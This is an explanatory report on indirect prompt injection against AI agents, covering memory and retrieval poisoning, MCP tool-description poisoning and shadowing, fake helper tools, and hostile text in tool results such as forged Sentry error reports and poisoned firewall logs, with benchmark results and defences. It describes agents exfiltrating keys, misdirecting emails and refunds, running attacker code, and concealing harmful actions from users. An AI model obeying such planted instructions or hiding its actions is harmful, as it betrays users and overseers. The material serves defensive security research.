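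Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks per product on the public websites, choosing ones that had worked in their own tests. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, Kimi saved 22 and Gemini 16. These results show that the simulated assistants were realistic, but they don't give a general success rate because the attacks were preselected.

The language of the document made little difference. The researchers repeated the test with 200 documents in 20 languages other than English, keeping the attack text in English. Success rates stayed within about two percentage points of those for false preferences in English documents, except for Kimi's, which fell from 95.0% to 87.5%. They did not test whether a translated attack would work as well.

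### How far prompt-based defences protected the memory

The researchers tested four defences that change only the text given to the model. The first was a plain warning against saving memories on instructions from a document. The second was a version of this warning that a program had improved by testing it against attacks. The third put markers around the document and a reminder after it, and the fourth combined the markers with the plain warning. They also produced an adapted attack by repeating their search for attack texts with the defence switched on. The table gives the success rate of the original attack, then of the adapted one, in making the model save false preferences and beliefs.

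| Model | Plain warning | Improved warning | Markers | Markers and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
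| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

No defence worked on every model. The improved warning nearly stopped the original attack, but the adapted attack still succeeded 64.6% of the time on Kimi. Markers protected Kimi much better than the warning did, but they barely protected DeepSeek. The combined defence was also weaker on GPT-5.4 when the documents were not in English, with the adapted attack succeeding 49.5% of the time instead of 26.4%.

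Even the low success rates may understate the risk. The researchers adapted the attack using a different model from the six in the table, so an attacker who practised on the target itself might do better. The attack's position in the document also matters. With markers in place, an adapted attack planted a false preference in Kimi 3% of the time when it was at the end of the document and 61% of the time when it was about a quarter of the way in. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose only from 4% to 8%.

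The warnings did little harm to normal use. The models called the memory tool for 839 of 840 direct requests to remember something, and saved the right content in 95%. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test letting users review, correct or delete memories. An assistant could, for example, ask the user to confirm before it saves anything while reading a document, so an attack that worked on the model would still fail unless the user approved the memory.

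### Controlling who can write

The shop can keep its refund rules in a separate knowledge base that only a few employees can edit. The software would search only that knowledge base when a customer asks for a refund, though the agent could still use forum posts to explain how to assemble a shelf. This stops the forum attack whatever the post says and however well it ranks, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password.

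A second person can review each change before it enters the store, and can spot a false fact that a filter would miss. This is practical for a refund policy that changes twice a year, but a service that indexes thousands of outside projects can't review every change. The store should keep the exact text the reviewer approved, because a web page can change after approval.

Context7 relies mainly on automated checks. Shannon describes a trust score, based on signals such as an account's age, followers and stars, that affects how high a library ranks. These signals are weak evidence of who controls an account today, so an attacker who steals an established account would inherit its score. Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* explains that a classifier checks each passage and the service does not index those it flags. Neither Shannon nor Context7 gives the share of attacks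 the classifier catches. Companies can also choose which sources their developers' agents may use, and Upstash gives the example of accepting only GitHub projects with more than 1,000 stars. An explicit list of trusted projects would be harder for an attacker to get around than a star threshold.

The software can also label each passage with its source, such as "shop policy" or "public forum". Labels probably help against doubtful claims, as the attached verdicts did in the LaunderBench test. But a model can still ignore a label, so the software should act on it too, for example by refusing any payment based on a forum post.

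### Cleaning documents before they enter the store

If the shop still wants to index text that strangers wrote, it can try to remove hostile instructions before storing a document. This also protects developers who use the store for training. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had models turn documents into questions and answers for training another model. The models obeyed instructions planted in the documents 88% of the time on average. A simple filter that removed passages with keywords and patterns typical of such instructions cut this to 13% and kept nearly all of the clean text.

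Attack success rates can make such defences look better than they are. A refusal counts as resisting the attack, so a defence could score well by refusing most questions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence. They found that defences stopped some attacks but also produced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without the defence. Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Architecture Matters* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the false answer and lacks the correct one, since a model may repeat a planted claim to refute it.

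Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, measured both attacks and useful work on 122 real documents, including company filings, federal rules and medical abstracts, each cut to at most 500 words. An LLM added hostile instructions to each document in that document's style. Pai's defence, also called PARSE, first scores how much a document tells its reader what to do. Documents with low scores get a simple paraphrase. For the others, an LLM scores each sentence for signs of an attack and lists the facts, and a second LLM rewrites the suspicious sentences. A final check confirms that every listed fact is still there.

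| Defence | Successful attacks (of 122) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 122) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 112 |
| Markers around the document | 23 | 113 |
| Task repeated after the document | 23 | 111 |
| Paraphrasing | 30 | 101 |
| Llama Guard 4, a guard model | 23 | 79 |
| PARSE | 19 | 106 |

PARSE allowed the fewest attacks, but only four fewer than simple markers, and the agent completed seven fewer tasks with PARSE. Pai reports that the improvement over no defence is not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven defences. PARSE costs about one cent per document and runs only once, when the document enters the store. Markers cost almost nothing, so these results give little reason to choose PARSE over them.

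Paraphrasing alone hardly helped, although it had cut attacks by 55 to 84% in Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents. It also removed useful details, in one case turning a sentence full of sales figures into a general remark about "substantial revenue growth". This is a problem for PARSE too, because 72 of the 122 documents received only the simple paraphrase. Pai did not keep the individual results, so nobody can check how well PARSE protected those documents.

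The attacks in this test did not target PARSE specifically. Pai points out that an attacker who knows the system could write an instruction so mild that PARSE would only paraphrase it. The attacker could also phrase an instruction as a fact, which PARSE would then preserve when rewriting the text. PARSE would preserve a made-up refund policy too, because it checks for hostile instructions and cannot tell whether a stated fact is true. The shop has to rely on controlling who can write policies to keep out false ones.

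## Hostile instructions in tool descriptions

A plugin's description of its own tools is usually in the context from the start, because the model needs it to decide which tool to call. In what security researchers call tool poisoning, an attacker writes hostile instructions into that description. These can influence the model before anyone has used the plugin, whereas a poisoned document reaches the model only if a search retrieves it.

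### How an application discovers tools

Suppose the shop wants its support agent to explain storm delays, so it adds a weather plugin that connects through MCP. The agent software, which MCP calls the client, sends the plugin's server a "tools/list" request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, gives an example of a weather server's reply. The reply contains a name ("get_weather"), a display title, a description and an input schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. The only parameter is a location, which has its own short description.

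The client puts the names, descriptions and schemas of all connected tools into the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the server a "tools/call" request.

A hostile server can return the same reply with one more sentence in it. The table uses a placeholder for that sentence.

| | Harmless tool | Poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|
| Name | get_weather | get_weather |
| What the user may see | Weather Information Provider | Weather Information Provider |
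| Description the model reads | Get current weather information for a location | Get current weather information for a location. [PLACEHOLDER: an instruction about refunds] |

The user sees no difference if the application shows only the title. The attacker could also put the sentence in the description of the location parameter, which fewer people would think to read.

### Why a tool that is never called can influence the agent

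Suppose the hidden sentence tells the model to send every refund to a certain account. A customer asks for a refund without mentioning the weather. Because the model reads all its tool descriptions before it chooses an action, it may still put the attacker's account in its call to the order plugin. The model never calls the weather server, so that server's log would show nothing unusual.

The security firm Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025), because the server influences the model before the user can approve or refuse any call. Restricting what the weather tool can do wouldn't help either, because the order plugin pays the refund and has permission to do so. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the weather tool's author is the party without authority.

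Models also have a good reason to follow tool descriptions. A legitimate description often contains instructions to, for example, write dates in a certain format or look up an order before changing it. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in a web page, but a model that ignored every instruction in a tool description would use its tools badly.

### The April 2025 disclosure

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, named the attack in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Its researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's description told the model to read two private files, put their contents in a third parameter called "sidenote", and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. One file held passwords for other MCP servers, and the other was a key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor's agent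 read both and sent their contents to the tool's server.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the window showed a simplified summary, and even its expanded view hid the key that the agent was about to send. A user who read the window carefully would still have approved the call, not knowing that it would steal the key.

In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a hostile one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a claim that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. It did not mention the change to the user, and the attacker's address appeared only in the parameters of the call. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, because one server's tool description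 changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

These were demonstrations on one product, and Invariant Labs gave no success rates. It also sells protection against such attacks.

### MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. They collected the descriptions of 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers and used LLMs to help write 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand. Each case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. In every case a genuine tool on the server could carry out the attack, so the agent never had to call the poisoned one.

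Wang and colleagues tested 16 models in 20 settings, running four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful call to a genuine tool. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused openly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of the failures, it called the poisoned tool itself. They did not count this as a success, but a real attacker might welcome it.

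Changing one parameter of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, succeeding 46.7% of the time on average. Getting the model to make an extra call on the pretext of a background check worked 26.7% of the time. A refund to the wrong account may therefore be a greater danger to the shop than a refund nobody requested.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. The four Qwen3 models can be compared directly.

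| Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made all four models much more vulnerable. The effect of size is less clear, since the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest model and the largest did better than the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of the low rates may also have occurred because models failed to connect a rule in one tool's description with a request about another tool.

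Wording that works in a document may not work in a tool description. Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an older test that hides instructions in the results of tool calls, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the texts written for MCPTox. A tool's result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description is one of many that have been there from the start. A hostile description therefore also has to state when its instruction applies, and giving a reason helps. A shop that tests its agent only with hostile documents could get a misleadingly good result.

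### Tests on newer models

The models in MCPTox are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They repeated the runs in 11 frameworks, which are ready-made code for building agents, and in one setup that connected to the models without a framework. In 26 scenarios, the attack was in the tool's description. The rest used other fields or routes, such as a tool's result. The researchers let the agents carry out their tool calls and set up a mock attacker's server to see what arrived.

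Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, but the models varied enormously.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

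Capability no longer predicts vulnerability in any simple way. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Some models now often refuse openly. Claude Opus 4.8 refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs. But a model can recognise an attack and still comply. Claude Sonnet 5 complied only ten times, but in four of those cases it told the user that the description contained a prompt injection and then sent the data.

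DeepSeek-R1's result is harder to interpret. In MCPTox, attacks on a model of that name succeeded 70.9% of the time, but the two tests used different attacks and scoring, and may have used different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model did its ordinary tasks, so a model that used tools poorly would have looked safe. This matters less for Claude Opus 4.8, whose refusals show that it noticed the attacks.

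The researchers counted 2,113 successful attacks. A request reached the mock attacker's server in 742 of them, and 255 of those requests carried the planted secret. These two numbers probably understate the danger, because in another 1,067 cases the agent called a tool on the hostile server, which recorded the call but did not forward it. In a real attack, the attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

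The choice of framework made little difference. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for hostile text, and attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 settings. Pydantic AI and AG2 had lower rates, although neither was designed to stop poisoned descriptions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects a new tool with the same name as an existing one, and 14 of the scenarios reused a name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls that the models requested.

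Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance rule succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the broad category of tool poisoning. Because these instructions differed in both language and pretext, the test can't show how much each contributed.

All the attacks came from published techniques, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model. The newest models may have seen similar examples in training, so an attacker who writes new attacks might succeed more than 0.4% of the time. The test included no Gemini model and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5.

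### Tools that insert themselves into a task

A description can also mislead an agent without giving it any suspicious instruction. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined hostile tools that pose as helpers for other tools. For example, the researchers added a tool described as converting company names into stock symbols, which a tool that finds financial news on Yahoo requires. Agents called the added tool before the news tool, even though the model already knew the symbols.

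Once the agent calls the helper, the attacker can collect data or corrupt the result. The helper can collect data by requesting it as a parameter. For example, a tool that "validates" a location might request the user's home address. The helper can corrupt the result by, for instance, returning the wrong stock symbol. In one test run, the agent looked up Nike's share price when it needed Netflix's. A hostile plugin in the shop could offer to check order numbers, then record customers' details or return the number of a more expensive order.

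Li and colleagues built an automated analyser called Chord to find out how many tools an attacker could exploit this way. For each target tool, Chord uses GPT-4o to write a hostile helper that should run before or after it. Chord then gives a test agent five tasks that need the target tool and records whether the agent also calls the helper. If the agent rarely does, Chord rewrites the helper's description, using phrases that models tend to prefer, and tries again. It then tests whether the helper can collect or corrupt data.

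The researchers found 281 tools for two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and tested the 66 they could set up without paying or building a complicated environment. Agents called the hostile helper alongside 50 of those 66 tools, or about 75%. The helper collected data in 48 cases and corrupted information in 45.

A tool counted as susceptible if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds. That rule is generous, but for the typical susceptible tool, a helper designed to run first succeeded in all five. The choice of model affects the results more than the rule does. When the researchers reused the LangChain helpers with other models, those designed to run first succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout's lower rate doesn't show that it is better at resisting the attack, because it often failed to work out which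 tool should come first. The study did not test the newer models that resisted poisoned descriptions well in July 2026. They might be no better at resisting a helper, because its description contains little that looks suspicious.

Li and colleagues call the 50 tools "vulnerable", which is slightly misleading because the tools work as designed. The weakness is in how the agent chooses what to call. A developer can still make a tool harder to exploit, for example by letting it accept a company's name as well as its stock symbol, so the agent has less reason to look for help.

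### What the MCP specification asks for

The specification marks requirements "must" and recommendations "should". Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call tools and sanitise outputs. These rules help honest developers avoid mistakes, but an attacker who runs a server will ignore them.

Most of the rules for clients are recommendations. Clients should make clear which tools the model can use, let a person refuse a call, and show the inputs before sending them. Showing the inputs would have revealed the stolen key in the Cursor experiment. Clients should also distinguish between tools with the same name on different servers, for example by adding a prefix. The general principles in the November 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), are stricter on one point, requiring applications to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool.

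A server can attach optional labels, called annotations, to its tools, for example to declare that a tool only reads data. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The protocol's maintainers (2026) explained in March that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They advise clients to enforce important limits with network controls or by running tools in a restricted environment.

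A client can ignore a tool's label and ask for confirmation every time, but a description is harder to treat as untrusted because the model has to read it to use the tool.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

MCP's maintainers describe the July 2026 edition as the largest revision since the protocol's launch. It affects a lot of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

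Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences from the previous edition. The revision removes the exchange of messages that used to open a session between client and server. Each request now carries the information the server needs, and a client can request the list of tools straight away. None of the listed changes requires anyone to check the text of tool descriptions.

A server must no longer vary its tool list from one connection to another, though it may still show different tools to users with different permissions. This could help a company that checks servers for others, because an honest server should give it the same list as everyone else with the same permissions, but a hostile server can break the rule. Servers must also state how long a client may keep a copy of the list and whether shared intermediaries may store it. A shared cache reduces traffic, but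 anyone who controls it could add a hostile sentence to an honest server's descriptions.

Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. Kale, a developer of agent systems, warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that anyone who can read or insert such an identifier may be able to misuse it. A poisoned description could tell the model to copy the identifier into a call to the attacker's server. The specification advises servers with authenticated users to check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket, which would make a stolen identifier useless to anyone else. Kale argues that the revision moves responsibility for security from the protocol to developers, but developers already had that responsibility for tool descriptions.

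### Showing descriptions in full

Invariant Labs recommends that applications show users the whole description and mark the parts the model reads. This would expose an obvious instruction about private files. The safeguard works best when someone with technical knowledge reads the text once, before connecting the plugin. The shop's developers could do this, but its customers never see the agent's tools and couldn't judge them.

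A reader may also miss an attack, because a plausible rule about routing emails looks like a technical detail and a fake helper's description can look entirely innocent. If an agent has dozens of tools, people will probably start approving descriptions without reading them. A server may also change its description after approval, so the application has to show every new version.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes *TRUSTDESC*, a proposal to generate a new description from the tool's code instead of using the plugin author's text. This would remove a hidden sentence about refunds that is unrelated to what the tool does. However, it requires access to the code, and many plugins run on their owners' servers, where the shop can't inspect them.

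### Scanning descriptions

When a client first receives tool descriptions, software can search them for signs of an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands followed by tool names or web addresses, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. The search for commands accounted for every detection.

Some of the 25 scenarios it missed delivered the attack outside the description. In others, the attacker phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. The invisible text is a minor problem for now, because those attacks failed on every model. Policies and foreign languages are a more serious gap, because the Chinese and German texts worked well.

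The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. An agent with 50 tools would therefore produce about

50 × 0.072 = 3.6

false alarms when it is first set up. A developer can review that many by hand, so this is a much smaller burden than false alarms on customers' messages. Six of the nine harmless descriptions triggered the scanner because they recommended another tool, which is useful advice for a model. Li and colleagues found that popular honest tools also use emphatic phrases like "ALWAYS USE THIS". A stricter scanner would reject more of them.

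A scanner is worth having because it takes few resources to run and stops the crudest attacks. However, it is unlikely to catch fake helper tools, whose descriptions can be as ordinary as those of legitimate tools.

### Isolating servers from one another

Shadowing works because the model reads the descriptions from all servers together. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, with public weather data in one group and financial records in another. The shop could use one agent for refunds, connected only to the order plugin, and another for questions about the weather, so the refund agent would never read the weather plugin's description. The weather agent's answers could still carry hostile text, so the shop would have to keep them away from the refund agent too.

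This separation must cover the step where a model chooses the tools. Li and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, a system that runs each tool in its own environment and requires the user's permission before one tool gets another's data, but a central planner still reads all the tool descriptions. They added a fake tool described as adding tax and tips to taxi fares, and the planner included it in all ten test runs. The user could still refuse to share the data, but the request would look reasonable.

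Another system, ACE, plans a task without looking at the available tools, then finds the tools that best match the plan. This protects the plan from hostile descriptions. In the researchers' test, however, ACE always selected a hostile fare calculator over the genuine one, because the attacker's description was closer to the wording of the plan.

Li and colleagues also tried four simpler defences on ten of the tools, including a filter for unnecessary tools and markers around tool results. Helpers designed to run first succeeded 78% of the time without a defence and 60 to 77% of the time with one. Two of the four defences inspect or mark only tool results, so they could do little about a description that had already led the agent to call the tool.

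Full isolation removes much of MCP's appeal, since users connect several servers so that one agent can combine them. A travel assistant that couldn't use both a calendar and a booking tool would be of little use. The shop's refund agent, however, would lose almost nothing because its job is narrow.

### Who should fix it

Invariant Labs calls MCP's trust in tool descriptions a "fundamental flaw" that the protocol, servers and clients all need to address. The NSA writes that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and that the protocol leaves too much to implementers. Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to require a label that separates plain descriptions from instructions. However, an attacker could attach the wrong label, and the model would still process both kinds of text as one sequence of tokens.

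The programmer Simon Willison argues that these weaknesses appear whenever someone gives a model tools and exposes it to untrusted instructions, with or without MCP. The attacks by Li and colleagues support this, since they worked on tools built for LangChain and LlamaIndex without MCP. Willison wants clients to show users the tool descriptions and alert them to any change.

The companies that might act on either view tend to hold someone else responsible. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five security reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected. Only one, sent to Deepset, which makes the framework Haystack, concerned tool poisoning itself, while the other four covered related weaknesses. The team behind MCP's software kit answered that applications should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library passes on information exactly as it receives it and is not the place for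 validation. Microsoft replied that an attacker would have to control a server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. Deepset also expects users to vet the servers they connect, but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Defenders of MCP are right that no protocol can determine whether a sentence about refunds is honest. But the specification could turn some of its recommendations into requirements, such as showing a call's full inputs before sending them. Client developers could still ignore these requirements, but companies could check a client against them before choosing it. Until then, the shop has to treat a new plugin's description as carefully as a change to its own system instructions, because the model reads both before every refund.

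## Hostile instructions in tool results

The shop's developers can read a tool's description before connecting the plugin, but they can't read in advance the results it will return. Every call adds new text to the context, and people who have nothing to do with the plugin may have written some of it.

### From a request to a result

When a customer asks where a parcel is, the support agent's model writes a tool call with the order number, and the agent software sends it to the order plugin's server. The server looks up the order in the shop's database and requests the delivery record from the courier. It combines both in one reply, usually in JSON, and the agent software adds that reply to the model's context as a tool result.

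| Part of the result | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | The shop's database | Shipped |
| Delivery record | The courier's system | Delivered on 3 March |
| Delivery note | The customer | Please leave it with a neighbour. [PLACEHOLDER: an instruction about refunds] |

Outside text enters when the server copies the customer's delivery note word for word into its reply. The customer typed the note at checkout, perhaps weeks earlier. The agent software then marks the whole reply as a tool result, so the note carries the same label as the order status.

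Any honest service that stores what strangers write, such as support tickets, product reviews or error reports, can deliver a hostile instruction, and the attacker only has to fill in a form. A dishonest or compromised service can change any part of the result, for example by reporting a delivered parcel as lost.

### Altered answers from weather, Wikipedia and news services

*Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Khazanchi et al., April 2024) is an early study of services that return false information. The researchers connected GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini to a weather service, Wikipedia and a news service. Each model received a question, queried the service and turned the reply into an answer. Before the model read the reply, the researchers changed places and temperatures in weather reports, dates in Wikipedia text, and the names of people, organisations and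 places in news articles.

They deleted these details, replaced them with false ones, or kept them but inserted something misleading, such as the word "no" before a date. The table gives the attack success rates. The weather figures are for attacks on both place and temperature.

| Service | Model | Deletion | Insertion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.4% | 64.5% | 93.5% |
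| Weather | Gemini | 90.3% | 79.1% | 89.7% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.6% | 30.1% | 73.6% |
| Wikipedia | Gemini | 55.8% | 33.7% | 63.8% |
| News | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0% | 11.8% | 84.4% |
| News | Gemini | 80.7% | 8.2% | 70.0% |

Deletion is an easy attack because a model that receives no date can only supply one from memory. The replacement figures average two rates, one for removing the true detail and one for getting the false one into the answer. The second rate, which matters more to an attacker who wants a particular lie believed, was 76% for news with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58% with Gemini. Inserting false names while leaving the true ones in the article rarely worked.

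Absurd changes sometimes failed to alter the models' answers. When the researchers changed the typical age for a midlife crisis to between 1 and 60, the model still answered 40 to 60. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model might ignore a random temperature but accept one that is wrong by a few degrees. They also write that Gemini was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to all three attacks on the weather service, but their figures consistently support this only for insertion.

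Both models are obsolete, and the study included no hostile instructions. Its main lesson probably still holds, because better training can't supply current facts such as today's temperature in Istanbul or whether a parcel has arrived. If the order plugin returns plausible but false information, the agent can detect this only by checking a second source, such as the courier's website.

### Agentjacking

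In June 2026, the firm Tenet Security showed that strangers can hijack coding agents through a legitimate service. Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how sending false error reports to Sentry, a service that records crashes in websites and apps, got coding agents to run the researchers' code. The firm calls this "agentjacking".

A website that uses Sentry has a key called a DSN in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish. Anyone can copy the key and report an error that never happened.

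Tenet's false report included a "Resolution" section with a command to run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the researchers used Markdown, a simple formatting language, in the error message and data field names. Sentry's MCP server passed the formatted text to the agent, where it looked identical to Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved Sentry errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the command with the developer's permissions.

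The command downloaded and ran a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet controlled this package and used it only to confirm that the attack worked. A criminal's package could have stolen cloud keys and passwords from the developer's computer.

A developer who asks an agent to fix errors wants it to act on what the error reports contain, so a fix planted there by an attacker looks like part of the job. This may be why, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, agents ran the command even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

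Tenet found usable keys for 2,388 organisations, which would let a stranger send them false reports. These organisations are at risk only if they also connect an agent to Sentry and let it run commands, and Tenet doesn't know how many do. Agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's package, and it reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in alarming numbers. Still, agents at real companies ran a stranger's code, which is stronger evidence than a simulation can give.

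Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Hackread writes that Sentry responded with a filter that blocks the text Tenet had used, which an attacker could avoid by choosing other words. Sentry could also remove formatting from anything that arrives with a public key to stop strangers from imitating its headings, but the command would remain. Tenet argues that the flaw is in the models and that no patch to Sentry will fix it. Neither Hackread nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a response from the companies that make the agents.

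### Logs that carry an attack inside

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports from the DEF CON security conference that Tenet later extended the attack to other services. One version starts with a web request that contains an instruction. The firewall of Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, blocks the request as hostile and records it word for word in a log. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent reads the instruction in the log, redirects the targeted company's web domain to the attacker and reports the problem as solved. This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

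The firewall blocked the request before it reached the website, but the log still contains the attacker's words, and the firewall's designers didn't expect a language model to read them. A shop could make the same mistake by filtering hostile messages out of its support agent's context and then asking another agent to summarise the filtered messages.

A second version used Datadog, a monitoring service, whose public keys Tenet found on more than 2,700 occasions. The third used Sentry again, which has its own AI agent, called Seer. Seer read a false report and adopted the planted fix as its own recommendation, which made the fix seem more credible. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code.

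Tenet also had one AI agent develop an attack on another. Whenever the target refused, its explanation revealed what wording it might accept, and the attacking agent tried again until it succeeded. This was a laboratory test in which both sessions ran without memory, but it suggests that an agent shouldn't explain its refusals in detail to whoever wrote the hostile text.

### A competition to attack 13 models

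Tenet tested a few polished attacks. To compare models, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

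The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text. In one, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The participant wrote a comment, disguised as a notice about platform policy, in another customer's review. A successful attack made the agent post a one-star review and tell the user it had posted five stars. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave it out of its final answer.

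The published rates for individual models exclude four pilot scenarios and ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. They include these:

| Model | Attack success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

These rates come from participants who were still experimenting. They could try an attack, read the agent's answer and request a verdict only if it looked promising. They requested 67,634 verdicts, and about 13% of those submissions succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts.

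The requirement to hide the harm also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria, such as hiding it, in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in 24% of such cases, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A shop loses money on a false refund whether or not the agent mentions it, so the rates for the harmful action alone are closer to the shop's risk.

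The attackers could also read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable for an attacker who has never seen the agent, but a patient attacker could learn much of this information by becoming a customer.

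Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by those that operated a computer, at 3.1%, and coding agents, at 2.5%. The coding rate is far below Tenet's 85%, but the two figures measure different things. Tenet counted how often a finished attack worked, and its attack didn't have to stay hidden. The competition's rates include the failed attempts participants made while developing their attacks.

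The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the original models and two additional ones. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the additions, compared with 45% on its predecessor. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 succeeded on Opus. Testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look safer than it is.

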